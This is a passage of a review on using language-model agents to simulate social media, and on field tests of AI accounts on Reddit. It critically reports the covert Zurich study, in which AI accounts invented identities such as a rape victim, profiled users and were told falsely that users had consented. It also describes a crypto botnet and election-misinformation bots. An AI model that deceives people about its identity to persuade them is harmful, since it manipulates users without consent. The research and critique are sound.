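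In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing reactions. They surveyed 204 people about their backgrounds, values and habits, and built an agent from each person's answers. The people and the agents then reacted to the same thirty posts. The two groups' average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, though people shared slightly more. Similar averages don't show that each agent liked the same posts as the person it was based on.

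When Liu and colleagues let agents spread news through a simulated network, true stories got more engagement than false ones, whereas earlier studies of human networks had found that false news spreads faster. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. If so, this simulation would be poorly suited to testing remedies for misinformation, even though its agents had passed a check on their average reactions.

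### Rebuilding a real forum

These simulations need operational validity, meaning that their output must be accurate enough for its purpose under the conditions where researchers intend to use it. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents and found that 15 were validated only subjectively, for example by judging whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers had asked a language model to make that judgement. Most simulations relied on a single run, although the same model can produce a different discussion each time.

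Larooij and Törnberg add that even the stricter studies often check the wrong thing. For example, researchers testing a new feed ranking may compare the agents' wording with real posts. But the effect of a ranking depends on which posts people react to and when, so matching the wording is of little use unless the ranking depends on it.

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) addressed this criticism in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated the technology section of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, in thirty runs of thirty simulated days each, and compared the results with thirty 30-day periods of real activity. They used a model without the usual safety restrictions because ordinary models are too agreeable for a contentious forum.

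| Average per 30-day period | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Pairs of users in contact who interacted repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Core users, as a share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% |

Tomašević and colleagues set the rates at which agents joined and left using other periods from the same forum, so the close match in user numbers is less impressive than it looks. The differences in toxicity are more informative. Opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while comments were about 15% less toxic. These errors partly cancel out, so overall toxicity (0.143 against 0.119 on the real forum) is much closer than toxicity in opening posts. A person who joined this replica would see aggressive opening posts and fairly mild replies, which would be a serious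 flaw in a study of whether hostile replies stop people from posting.

Voat also had a small core of very active users who repeatedly interacted with each other. The simulation's core was larger and more loosely connected, probably in part because its agents had no memory of their own. An agent that opened a thread saw at most three earlier items, so it couldn't recognise users it had befriended or argued with the week before.

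### AI accounts outside the laboratory

Agents that represent AI accounts should resemble real AI accounts, but they don't have to resemble people. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early example from Twitter in 2023, a group of 1,140 accounts that linked to the same three suspicious websites and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's refusals that some accounts had posted by accident, and this led them to the group.

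These accounts used stolen selfies and followed each other in a dense cluster. Any two of them were about twelve times as likely to be linked by a reply as two accounts in a comparison group. Most laboratory agents don't share a common purpose. Each of Donkers and Ziegler's accounts acted on its own opinion, and none worked for an operator who wanted to sell something. The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* came closer because they all spread false claims about one ballot measure, but they did so for only about twenty minutes.

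Yang and Menczer found a botnet because its operator carelessly let the accounts post the language model's refusals. Their search would have missed a botnet whose operator filtered these out, so the AI accounts researchers know about may differ from those they haven't found. Software for detecting AI-written text couldn't reliably identify even the accounts in this botnet.

On two public sites, every account is an AI agent, which makes the agents easier to observe. One of them, Chirper.ai, resembles X and opened in April 2023. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed a year of its activity, covering 7 million posts by 32,000 agents. Over time, the agents' posts moved away from their original personas, connected agents wrote more alike, and the posts became easier to tell from human ones. Hashemi and Macy take these changes as a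 sign that the agents influenced each other, though updates to the underlying model could also have caused posts to move away from a persona. A fifteen-minute experiment would miss this drift, whatever its cause.

Moltbook, the Reddit clone, is much larger. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 4.2 million posts and 185,000 active agents in its first eight months. Activity peaked near 124,000 agents a week around the launch, then fell by more than 90%. A security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. A typical Moltbook account therefore doesn't seem to be a lone agent with its own views, or to stay for months.

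Some patterns on Moltbook look human. A few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post fades about as fast as on Twitter. But a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Large discussions on Moltbook also consist mainly of separate replies to the opening post and rarely develop into long back-and-forth exchanges.

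Researchers disagree about how social the agents' behaviour is. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of their communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether the activity only superficially imitates human behaviour, without sustained exchange. Both could be true, because an agent can learn what a community rewards without having a long conversation.

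Moltbook also shows that some common checks on simulations prove little. Many researchers have defended their agents by noting that a few accounts or posts get most of the attention, as on human sites. Moltbook easily passes that check. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, a more unequal split than in human systems. Yet Moltbook's agents differ plainly from people in other ways. In a sample of 485 threads, Chakraborty and colleagues measured a toxicity of 0.013, even lower than in their own simulation. Agents also often turned discussions of entertainment or relationships toward being an AI.

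None of these sites is a model for every AI account. Moltbook's agents talk to other agents and have little reason to hide that they are AI, while a covert bot on X has to hide it from the people it talks to. Researchers studying covert persuasion would do better to copy the botnet's shared goal and coordination than Moltbook's style.

### One agent is one example of AI

Suppose 10,000 people meet the same agent, with one model and one prompt, and become more civil. The experiment gives a precise estimate of that agent's effect. But if the researchers conclude that "AI participants make people more civil", they are generalising from one agent, however many people met it.

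The remedy is stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of whatever the conclusion is about. It applies Brunswik's argument about situations to the agents themselves. A formula shows why more people can't replace more agents. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one agent to another, k the number of agents and N the number of people, half of them in a control group without AI. With outcomes in standard deviations, the standard error of the average effect across all such agents is:

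√(τ² ÷ k + 4 ÷ N)

A larger N shrinks only the second term. If τ is 0.2, an invented but plausible figure, the results are:

| Agents | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

Adding nine more agents cuts the error by more than half, while adding nine thousand more people barely reduces it. This calculation assumes that the agents are a random sample of the kind being studied. Nobody has a list of all AI accounts to draw from, so researchers have to choose agents that differ in ways likely to matter, such as their model, goal and manner.

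Liu and colleagues' simulations show how much the model can matter. They ran the same network with three models, first without fact-checking and then with agents able to add corrective notes to posts. These are the likes per true news post:

| Model | No fact-checking | Community notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Without fact-checking, DeepSeek's agents gave over forty times as many likes as GPT-4o's. When fact-checking notes were added, likes fell with DeepSeek but rose with the other two models. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a team that had used only one model would have had no reason to suspect that its results depended on which model it chose.

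Some experiments need only one agent, such as a company's test of what its own moderator bot does. Vuk and colleagues' experiments are good evidence about bots built like theirs, but weaker evidence about AI participants in general.

Using more models helps less when agents stand in for people. It can show that a result depends on one model's habits, and it may make the crowd more varied. On Moltbook, where agents run on several models, comment similarity was 0.321, compared with 0.225 for people and 0.458 for the persona agents, though Moltbook's communities also discuss different things. But if every model is more polite than people are, a mixture of ten will also be too polite, and only a comparison with people can reveal a bias that all the models share.

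Agents have to be compared with real accounts in the same setting as the experiment. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small Llama model write replies as particular X users and measured how closely the sentiment of those replies followed that of the users' real ones. With examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.39 in English and 0.07 in German. Further training on users' real posts and replies raised the correlations to 0.59 and 0.25. A team that checked its agents only in English would badly overestimate how well they imitate users writing in German.

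### Checking agents, and checking them again

A robustness audit tests whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the agents. It starts with repeated runs of the same set-up, which show how much the outcome varies by chance. But repeated runs can make a simulation look more dependable than it is. In Tomašević and colleagues' study, the number of new threads varied more than four times as much between real periods on Voat as between simulated ones. The thirty runs measured the software's behaviour precisely but understated how much this number varied on the forum.

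The researchers then changed one setting at a time in a shorter version of the Voat simulation. Switching to neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, while changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, made little difference. So anyone who uses these agents to study hostility should test several sets of personas before testing different temperatures.

All-agent runs can show which settings change the agents' behaviour most, but researchers still need human participants to find out whether those settings change the treatment's effect on people. To audit Donkers and Ziegler's experiment, researchers could rewrite the hostile and mild prompts in several ways, generate each crowd with several models, and check whether people still comment less when the crowd is hostile.

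An audit also goes out of date when a site changes the programs that run its accounts. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that Chirper.ai ran on ChatGPT. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later period in which the site ran mainly on Claude 3.7, with short summaries of past encounters as memory. Newer models won't necessarily be better stand-ins for people, since developers train them to be helpful and polite, and GPT-5.2 was still far less toxic than Reddit users.

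Researchers can guard against this by using a model they can store and run again, as Tomašević and colleagues did, but the AI accounts people meet will gradually become less like the stored model. A repeat of the experiment could include both the stored model and a current one, each with its own randomly assigned participants. If the stored model's effect has changed since the original study, the likely cause is a change in the participants. Any difference between the two models' effects in the repeat would show the effect of using the newer model.

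## What does a replica platform leave out?

A replica platform can copy a site's feed and buttons, and its AI accounts can reply to people, but it can't easily copy participants' friends, their reputations or the other things competing for their attention. These omissions can distort results in different directions. When participants have little else to read, a post tends to look more influential than it would be on a real site, while a ten-minute session can hide effects that build up over months.

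### Friends, reputation and consequences

Nobody a participant knows sees what they do on a replica platform, so their likes and comments have none of the usual consequences for their reputation. *Outer Limits* (2026), which describes a way to alter content inside Reddit's own interface, makes this point.

Without friends or colleagues on the platform, people lose both the social risks and the social rewards of posting, so it is hard to predict whether they will post more or less. They should be bolder if a clumsy comment can't embarrass them in front of a colleague. But they also can't win a friend's approval, and Grüning and colleagues list the lack of genuine social rewards among the reasons it is difficult to get people to use simulated platforms.

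A treatment that works through reputation may also have a different effect on a real platform. People who use Capraro and Celadin's share button, which includes the words "I think this news is accurate", are vouching for a headline. Doing that in front of friends is a bigger commitment, so the replica feed probably understated the button's effect. People would probably also be more likely to go silent in front of a hostile crowd if their colleagues could read the insults. These are guesses, since neither Capraro and Celadin nor Donkers and Ziegler varied who was watching.

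In most replicas all the accounts are strangers to each other, which probably makes AI accounts look more persuasive than they are. On a real site, someone who reads an AI account's argument about basic income may also see what their sister thinks, and will usually trust the sister more. But replicas could understate the influence of an AI account that spends months becoming someone's friend, because that can't happen in a ten-minute experiment.

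### The choice to read or leave

People who join an experiment have agreed to pay attention to its content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, software randomly assigned people to a conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Random assignment is a sound way to compare persuaders, but on a real site many of these people would never have started a political conversation with a stranger.

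Political scientists call this the problem of the captive audience. Outside experiments, people mostly choose media that suit their tastes and opinions, a habit known as selective exposure. Arceneaux and Johnson studied it in American partisan television in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2012). In one week of January 2012, the most popular partisan news programme averaged 3.4 million viewers, while about 130 million people vote in a national election. An experiment that makes everyone watch such a programme measures its maximum effect. This is a sensible place to start, because a message that can't persuade a captive audience probably won't persuade anyone else, but it doesn't show how much the programme changes the country.

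An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a post by an AI account shifts opinion by 4 points on a 100-point scale among people whom researchers make read it. On a platform, the ranking software shows the post to 25% of users, and 40% of those read it. The average shift across all users is:

4 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.4 points

If the people who willingly read such posts respond only half as much as the average person, it is:

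2 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

So the experiment could accurately measure the effect on its own participants and still overstate the effect on the platform's users by a factor of ten or twenty. The smaller effect could still matter, since on a site with 100 million users, ten million people would have read the post.

The same arithmetic explains why researchers force people to read. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an average shift of 0.4 points takes about a hundred times as many people as detecting a shift of 4 points.

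Users of a real platform can also respond to hostility by leaving. Donkers and Ziegler's participants commented less among hostile accounts, but they had ten minutes to fill and nowhere else to go on the site. On X, some of them would have closed the thread or the app. An experiment with a captive audience may therefore overstate how much a hostile crowd changes opinions and understate how many people it drives away.

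### Do willing readers respond less?

Arceneaux and Johnson expected regular viewers of partisan news to be harder to persuade because they have firmer opinions and are used to the arguments. In some of their experiments, they let people change channels with a remote control. In a later summary, they report that choice weakened the influence of partisan news because fewer people watched it and those most open to persuasion were the most likely to avoid it.

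To measure this difference, researchers can add a group whose members choose for themselves, as Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) proposed in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*. In the invented example, suppose people randomly assigned to read the post average 54 on the opinion scale and people assigned not to read it average 50. In a third group, where people choose whether to read the post, 40% read it and the group as a whole averages 50.8.

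Random assignment makes the three groups alike at the start. The choosing group differs from the group that didn't read only because 40% of its members read the post, so those 40% must account for the whole difference of 0.8 points:

(50.8 − 50) ÷ 0.40 = 2 points

Similarly, it differs from the group that had to read only because 60% of its members declined:

(54 − 50.8) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 5.3 points

The post would therefore move reluctant readers by 5.3 points and willing ones by 2, although the ordinary experiment shows only the average of 4. The calculation assumes that a post has the same effect on a person whether they or a researcher picked it.

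It also works only when there are two options. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) needed three in *Persuading the enemy*, to compare a conservative source, a liberal one and something unrelated to politics. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions and tasks, half the participants got an article at random and the other half chose one. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, but Fox's opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC's supported it. The Food Network's was about buying groceries.

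Among people who got an article at random, the researchers compared the opinions of those who read Fox with those who read MSNBC:

| Source people said they preferred | Shift towards Fox's position (0 to 100 scale) | Chose that source when free to |
|---|---|---|
| Food Network | 4 points | 81% |
| Fox News | 3.5 points | 84% |
| MSNBC | 1.8 points, not statistically significant | 82% |

The order fits Arceneaux and Johnson's theory, but the differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the entertainment group runs from about 1.4 to 7.4 points and includes both of the other estimates.

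The last column is there because the analysis groups people by what they said they would read, and nearly a fifth then chose something else. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tested how much this matters by supposing that people who say they prefer entertainment and people who choose it had different opinions after reading the same article. If those opinions differed by 2 points on average, the true effect on people who choose entertainment could be zero. After allowing for sampling error, a difference of 1 point was enough. They think larger differences are unlikely, but the estimates don't have much room for error.

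In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues repeated the design with people who had agreed to let a company record their web browsing. People who preferred entertainment were persuadable whether the researchers identified their preferences from their answers or their browsing. Keen consumers of partisan news seemed persuadable by the other side's outlet when identified from their answers, but the views of those identified from their browsing changed little, and mostly towards their own side.

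Earlier studies disagree about what happens when people are forced to see the other side's news. Arceneaux and Johnson report that it hardened people's views, but De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found the opposite. Using articles about marijuana, De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that swapping the articles would have cut the gap between people who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC from 16 points to about 10. They picked marijuana partly because the two parties were less divided on it, but they found largely similar patterns on three other topics. It is therefore hard to say whether a person who can't escape an argumentative AI account will moderate their views or harden them.

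Willing audiences may sometimes respond more. In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2025) asked 883 Americans for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement. Software drew a price separately, and people whose minimum was below that price watched an ad and received the price. Overstating their minimum could not raise the payment and could lose them a deal they would have liked, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

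An advertisement against gun control reduced support for it by about the same amount among eager and reluctant viewers. An advertisement for gun control moved gun laws up by 0.33 places when people ranked five issues by importance, but only among the third of viewers who were most willing to watch. The confidence interval for that effect starts at 0.01, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, an advertisement meant to rouse supporters might well work best on people who want to see it.

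Halving the effect for willing readers is therefore a reasonable pessimistic case, but researchers would have to measure the actual effect for each kind of message. Leeper (2017), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, also found that effects differed between people who would choose different messages, and warned that these choices are complicated.

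### Competing content

How many people choose to read something depends on what else they could read. In De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of those with a free choice picked a political article, a share that would be extraordinary on a real news site. In a pretest with several entertainment options, such a large majority chose entertainment that the researchers couldn't afford enough participants to study the people who chose politics, so they went back to offering one entertainment option.

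In most replicas, posts have even less competition for attention. Everyone in Donkers and Ziegler's feed was discussing basic income, and Chakraborty and colleagues' threads were supposed to be about Thanksgiving. An AI account in such a feed doesn't compete with posts about football, a cousin's wedding or a dog. The experiments therefore almost certainly overstate how many people would read its posts on a real platform, and probably how well they would remember them.

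If researchers add a few alternatives, the result depends on which ones they choose. Srinivasan shows that a more attractive alternative changes who counts as a willing reader, and can even reverse the apparent difference between willing and reluctant readers. A sensible set of alternatives would come from participants' own feeds.

### Ranking that learns

Commercial sites use each user's reactions to decide what to show that user and others. Donkers and Ziegler's feed adjusted to each participant's behaviour, but every participant had a separate copy of the site, so nobody's reactions changed anyone else's feed. Hoes and colleagues still list engagement-based and personalised ranking as planned features of VIRENA.

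Without this kind of ranking, a replica can understate the effects of treatments that attract reactions and overstate the effects of those that don't. Suppose a site shows posts in rounds, and after each round multiplies a post's audience by its reaction rate relative to the average. If an AI account's posts get 20% more reactions than average, their audience after five rounds is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times that of an average post. If a civility prompt leads people to write posts that get 20% fewer reactions, their audience shrinks to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the average. A replica that shows every post to the same number of people would not reproduce either change. Small differences can still compound on real platforms, although their ranking systems are more complicated and companies can set them to favour civil posts.

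Researchers leave these loops out partly on purpose. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that keeping participants separate makes it easier to tell what caused a result, but removes the interactions that might magnify or cancel the effect on a real platform.

### Months of use

A short session can exaggerate the appeal of something new, such as a "Thought-provoking" button. But repetition can strengthen an effect, perhaps enough to offset much of the reduction in the exposure calculation.

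Suppose the AI account publishes a similar post every day. Each one adds 0.4 points to the average shift across all users, and a tenth of whatever has built up fades before the next. The average stops rising when the daily loss equals the daily gain, which happens at:

0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 points

After a month, the average effect would already be 3.8 points, nearly as large as the effect of making everyone read one post. If half the accumulated effect faded each day, the average would level off at 0.8 points. The result depends almost entirely on how fast opinions drift back, and an experiment with one questionnaire at the end of a session can't measure that.

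The larger figure is plausible only if different people read the posts on different days. If the same tenth of users read them every day, each would have to shift by 40 points to produce an average of 4, which is hard to believe. It also requires the thirtieth post to work as well as the first, but Arceneaux and Johnson expected regular audiences to become less responsive. Lin and Pennycook's ads reminding users about accuracy kept working on Twitter for up to 22 days, but the effect of repeated arguments may fade differently.

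### The people who join paid studies

Many participants in replica experiments come from sites that pay people to take part in research, and reweighting can't add a group that never signed up. Grüning and colleagues warn that the commercial panels used for browser-extension studies may miss heavy users of social media, and replicas often recruit from the same panels. Recruiting through ads on social media reaches heavy users more easily.

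Researchers also often select for careful readers. Srinivasan, for example, accepted only people whose previous clients had approved at least 99% of their work, and paid them only if they answered two questions about the advertisement correctly. These are sensible ways to get usable data, but they exclude many people who skim, so any treatment that people have to read, such as a long argument from an AI account, will tend to look more effective.

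The bias can also lead a study to underestimate treatments aimed at unusual users. Accuracy prompts worked on Facebook and Twitter only among people who had recently shared misinformation. A panel with few such people would make the prompts look less effective than they are for the users who matter most.

People who volunteer for research don't always differ from others in the ways one would expect. Wittenberg and colleagues cite evidence that people who let researchers track their browsing have much the same attitudes to online privacy as everyone else. But agreeing to software that runs unnoticed is different from agreeing to talk to strangers for fifteen minutes, which may put off shy people in particular.

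### When AI accounts become common

Some effects would appear only if AI accounts made up a large part of a platform and people changed their habits in response. In a replica, researchers usually fix the number of agents or how often they post, and participants arrive with expectations from the sites they already use. Their reactions may be a good guide to the effects of the first few AI accounts, but a poor one to the effects of millions of them after a year.

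Trust is the clearest example. Suppose a person who posts a question gets two replies from people, each worth 1 unit to them. Two AI accounts then add equally useful replies, and the total doubles from 2 to 4. A short experiment would record this gain. Now suppose AI accounts become so common that people stop assuming a person wrote any given reply, and value every reply at 40% of what they did before. The four replies are now worth 1.6 in total, less than the two human replies were worth at first. The AI accounts have made human replies less valuable, even on threads where no AI account ever posted.

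People might also change what they write. Someone who expects most answers to come from programs may stop asking for sympathy and ask only factual questions. Others may post more photographs of themselves or mention shared acquaintances to show that they are human. If so, an AI account that fits in well now could seem out of place a year later.

People may also leave a platform because of its AI accounts, and their leaving can lead others to leave. On a site with 1,000 people and 250 AI accounts, a fifth of the accounts are AI. If 250 people leave because of them, the share rises to a quarter, which gives those who remain more reason to leave. AI accounts could also encourage people to stay. In Chakraborty and colleagues' threads, they answered many students whom people would have ignored, and newcomers who get answers might stay. A short replica experiment can't show which effect would be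 larger.

Raising the share of agents in a replica wouldn't show what people do after they have had months to get used to the change, their friends have moved elsewhere and the company has changed its rules. If researchers filled 80% of a discussion with AI accounts and told participants, they would learn only how people who are used to today's sites react to a sudden change.

### Which omissions researchers can repair

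Letting participants choose what to read is the easiest feature to add. A replica could open on a page of discussions, only one of which contains the treatment. Some participants would choose freely among them, and others would have to read the treated discussion. Everyone would receive full pay even if they left early, so that researchers could treat leaving as an outcome. If participants agreed to share their browsing records, researchers could check whether people who choose political discussions in the replica also choose political content elsewhere online. Srinivasan notes that there is little direct evidence that choices in an experiment predict choices outside it.

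Longer studies are also possible. Condom-Tibau and colleagues treat duration as a choice for each study, not a fixed limit of the method. Alister and colleagues' groups used a private server for three days and Chakraborty and colleagues' threads stayed open for four, but the software would allow three months. The obstacles are money, dropout and boredom. Grüning and colleagues add that a simulated site posing as a real one becomes less believable over time, although researchers can avoid this by presenting it honestly as a new, small site.

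Researchers could bring in real relationships by recruiting a sports club or a circle of friends together and having them post under their own names. This would also put some of their reputation at stake, because anyone who posted a rude comment would have to see the others again. The study would need many such groups, and its results would apply better to a WhatsApp group than to replies under a stranger's post.

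Competing content and ranking are harder to reproduce. Hoes and colleagues plan to let researchers import posts from existing platforms, which would help with competing content. Researchers can also write ranking software that learns, but a few hundred participants produce very little data for it to learn from, and outsiders don't know exactly how a company's ranking system works.

No replica can reproduce a person's whole public reputation, or how millions of people adjust to a platform full of AI accounts. A long experiment that gave entire communities different shares of AI accounts could capture some of that adjustment within each community. But community members would still spend the rest of their online time on other sites, where the share hadn't changed.

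## What has happened when AI participants were tested on real platforms?

Researchers have rarely tested AI accounts on real platforms, and the results are mixed. AI comments on a Reddit debating forum earned far more credit for changing people's views than human comments usually do, though the comparison has serious flaws. Awards from bots didn't make people more active, and AI replies to hateful posts helped in one trial and failed in another. AI fact-checking notes on X got better ratings than human ones but were less likely to be displayed. None of these trials repeated a replica experiment, so we can't tell from them how much of a replica's effect would also appear on a real site.

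### The covert study on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster gives it a mark called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there and counted the deltas the accounts earned.

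The researchers described the results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI comment. The first was based only on the post. The second also used guesses about the poster, such as their age and politics, drawn from what they had written on Reddit. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

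| Type of comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using the post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, also using personal information | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies to the post | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the three AI rows comparable with each other. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and the 1.2-percentage-point difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about 4 points. So there is no evidence that personal information helped. Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, but that 7.8-point difference is only just statistically significant.

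The comparison with people is much weaker, because nobody assigned human comments to posts at random. People choose which posts to answer, and some write one line while others write an essay. The AI accounts posted long arguments, usually soon after the post appeared, and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The researchers report that the results held after they accounted for timing. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least thirty comments in the previous year. The AI comments that used personal information did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least thirty deltas before that year. Careless human comments are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in which posts people and the AI answered.

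The study also had no comparison group of posts without an AI comment. An author who gave a delta to an AI account might otherwise have given one to a person who made the same point an hour later, so we can't tell from the study whether the AI accounts increased the number of people who changed their minds.

### Missing posts and conflicting totals

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers left out posts that were deleted after the AI commented. People who found the replies annoying or unconvincing may have been more likely to delete their posts, in which case the analysis leaves out many of the AI's failures.

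The rates in the table imply about 70 deltas across the 478 posts. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate for all 1,061 would be about 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, but well below the three- to sixfold advantage the researchers reported. This comparison may understate the AI advantage, because the abstract doesn't say whether the human figure leaves out deleted posts. If it does, adding them back would lower the human rate too.

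The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. This doesn't contradict the 17% and 18%, because the abstract counts one result for each surviving post, while the larger totals appear to cover everything the accounts wrote. About half of the 137 deltas must therefore have gone to comments outside the analysis, such as those on posts that were later deleted.

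Follow-up replies probably account for only part of the difference. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied the public archive of the AI comments, which has 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. Almost every comment is in a different thread. The threads span five Reddit forums, so some of the activity took place outside r/ChangeMyView. The abstract describes the experiment as still running, so later comments may have added to the totals. Without a full paper or the original data, outsiders can't fully reconcile the counts.

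### What a delta measures

A delta is a public gesture by someone who came to the forum to hear counterarguments. In the abstract's example, someone who posted about teachers' pay thanks a commenter for raising factors they had ignored. The poster made a real concession but may still hold the same opinion about pay. Some deltas may be given out of politeness, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. Human comments can receive deltas for the same reasons, so this weakens the claim that AI "persuaded" 18% of people more than it weakens the comparison between AI and human comments.

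The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the archived comments, and it labelled 43% as claiming a personal, professional or social identity. Users may therefore have awarded some deltas for an invented life story rather than for the argument. The archive doesn't show which of the three groups each comment came from, so readers can't check whether false identities were more common in one group.

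According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that the comments were AI-generated. Asking them would have given stronger evidence, since a person who suspects a bot can stop replying without saying why. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members later pointed out that the researchers also couldn't be sure the users their accounts argued with were human.

### Would consent have spoiled the study?

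The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed members on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. Their abstract adds a scientific reason: earlier persuasion experiments relied on paid participants who knew researchers were watching them.

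The moderators objected that members had not agreed to take part and that the accounts had manipulated them. One account had posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They also noted that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

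Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The article also quotes an instruction to one of the AI models that falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

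The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it also said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review studies more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments.

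The researchers were right that disclosure changes how people respond, whether through labels or general warnings. But avoiding that effect didn't require false claims of rape or secret profiles of the members. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without telling them which accounts were artificial. If the moderators would have refused, that was a reason not to run the study there.

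Secrecy also helped the researchers less than they suggest. It let them observe people who weren't expecting an experiment, but the study still couldn't answer its main question because it had no randomised comparison with human comments or with posts that received no AI comments.

Covert experiments can also damage the communities they study. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. If members have become more suspicious, nobody can repeat the study under the original conditions.

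### Awards from bots

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a much milder intervention. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments in twelve Reddit forums about general advice and information. They left about a ninth of these alone. The users who wrote the rest each got a short private message and an award worth one dollar, which appears as a badge under the post or comment.

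The award came either from an apparently human account or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said they had won a lottery. Oda and colleagues compared what each recipient wrote in the twelve hours after the award with what they wrote in the week before it.

Awards didn't increase the number of contributions recipients made or words they wrote, whichever account sent the awards. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to an apparently human account than to a bot. They were also less likely to reply to an apparently human account when the award came from a lottery than when it praised their logic or morals. So at least some recipients had noticed what kind of account sent the award and why they received it.

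The bot's lottery message seemed to discourage people. Those who got it made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009). But these p-values are uncorrected. Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust for the number of tests using the Holm–Bonferroni method, then dropped the plan when the results surprised them. Even if we count only the eight comparisons between an award and the control group on one outcome, the method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. Neither result meets that threshold, and the researchers ran many more comparisons. The discouraging effect is worth testing in another experiment, but it has not been established.

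The lack of a positive effect is also uncertain. Activity on Reddit comes in bursts, which makes modest changes hard to detect with about 270 people in each group. Some recipients may never have seen the award, and Reddit changed its award notifications halfway through the study. Reddit also shadow-banned two of the "human" accounts, which normally means hiding an account's activity without telling its owner.

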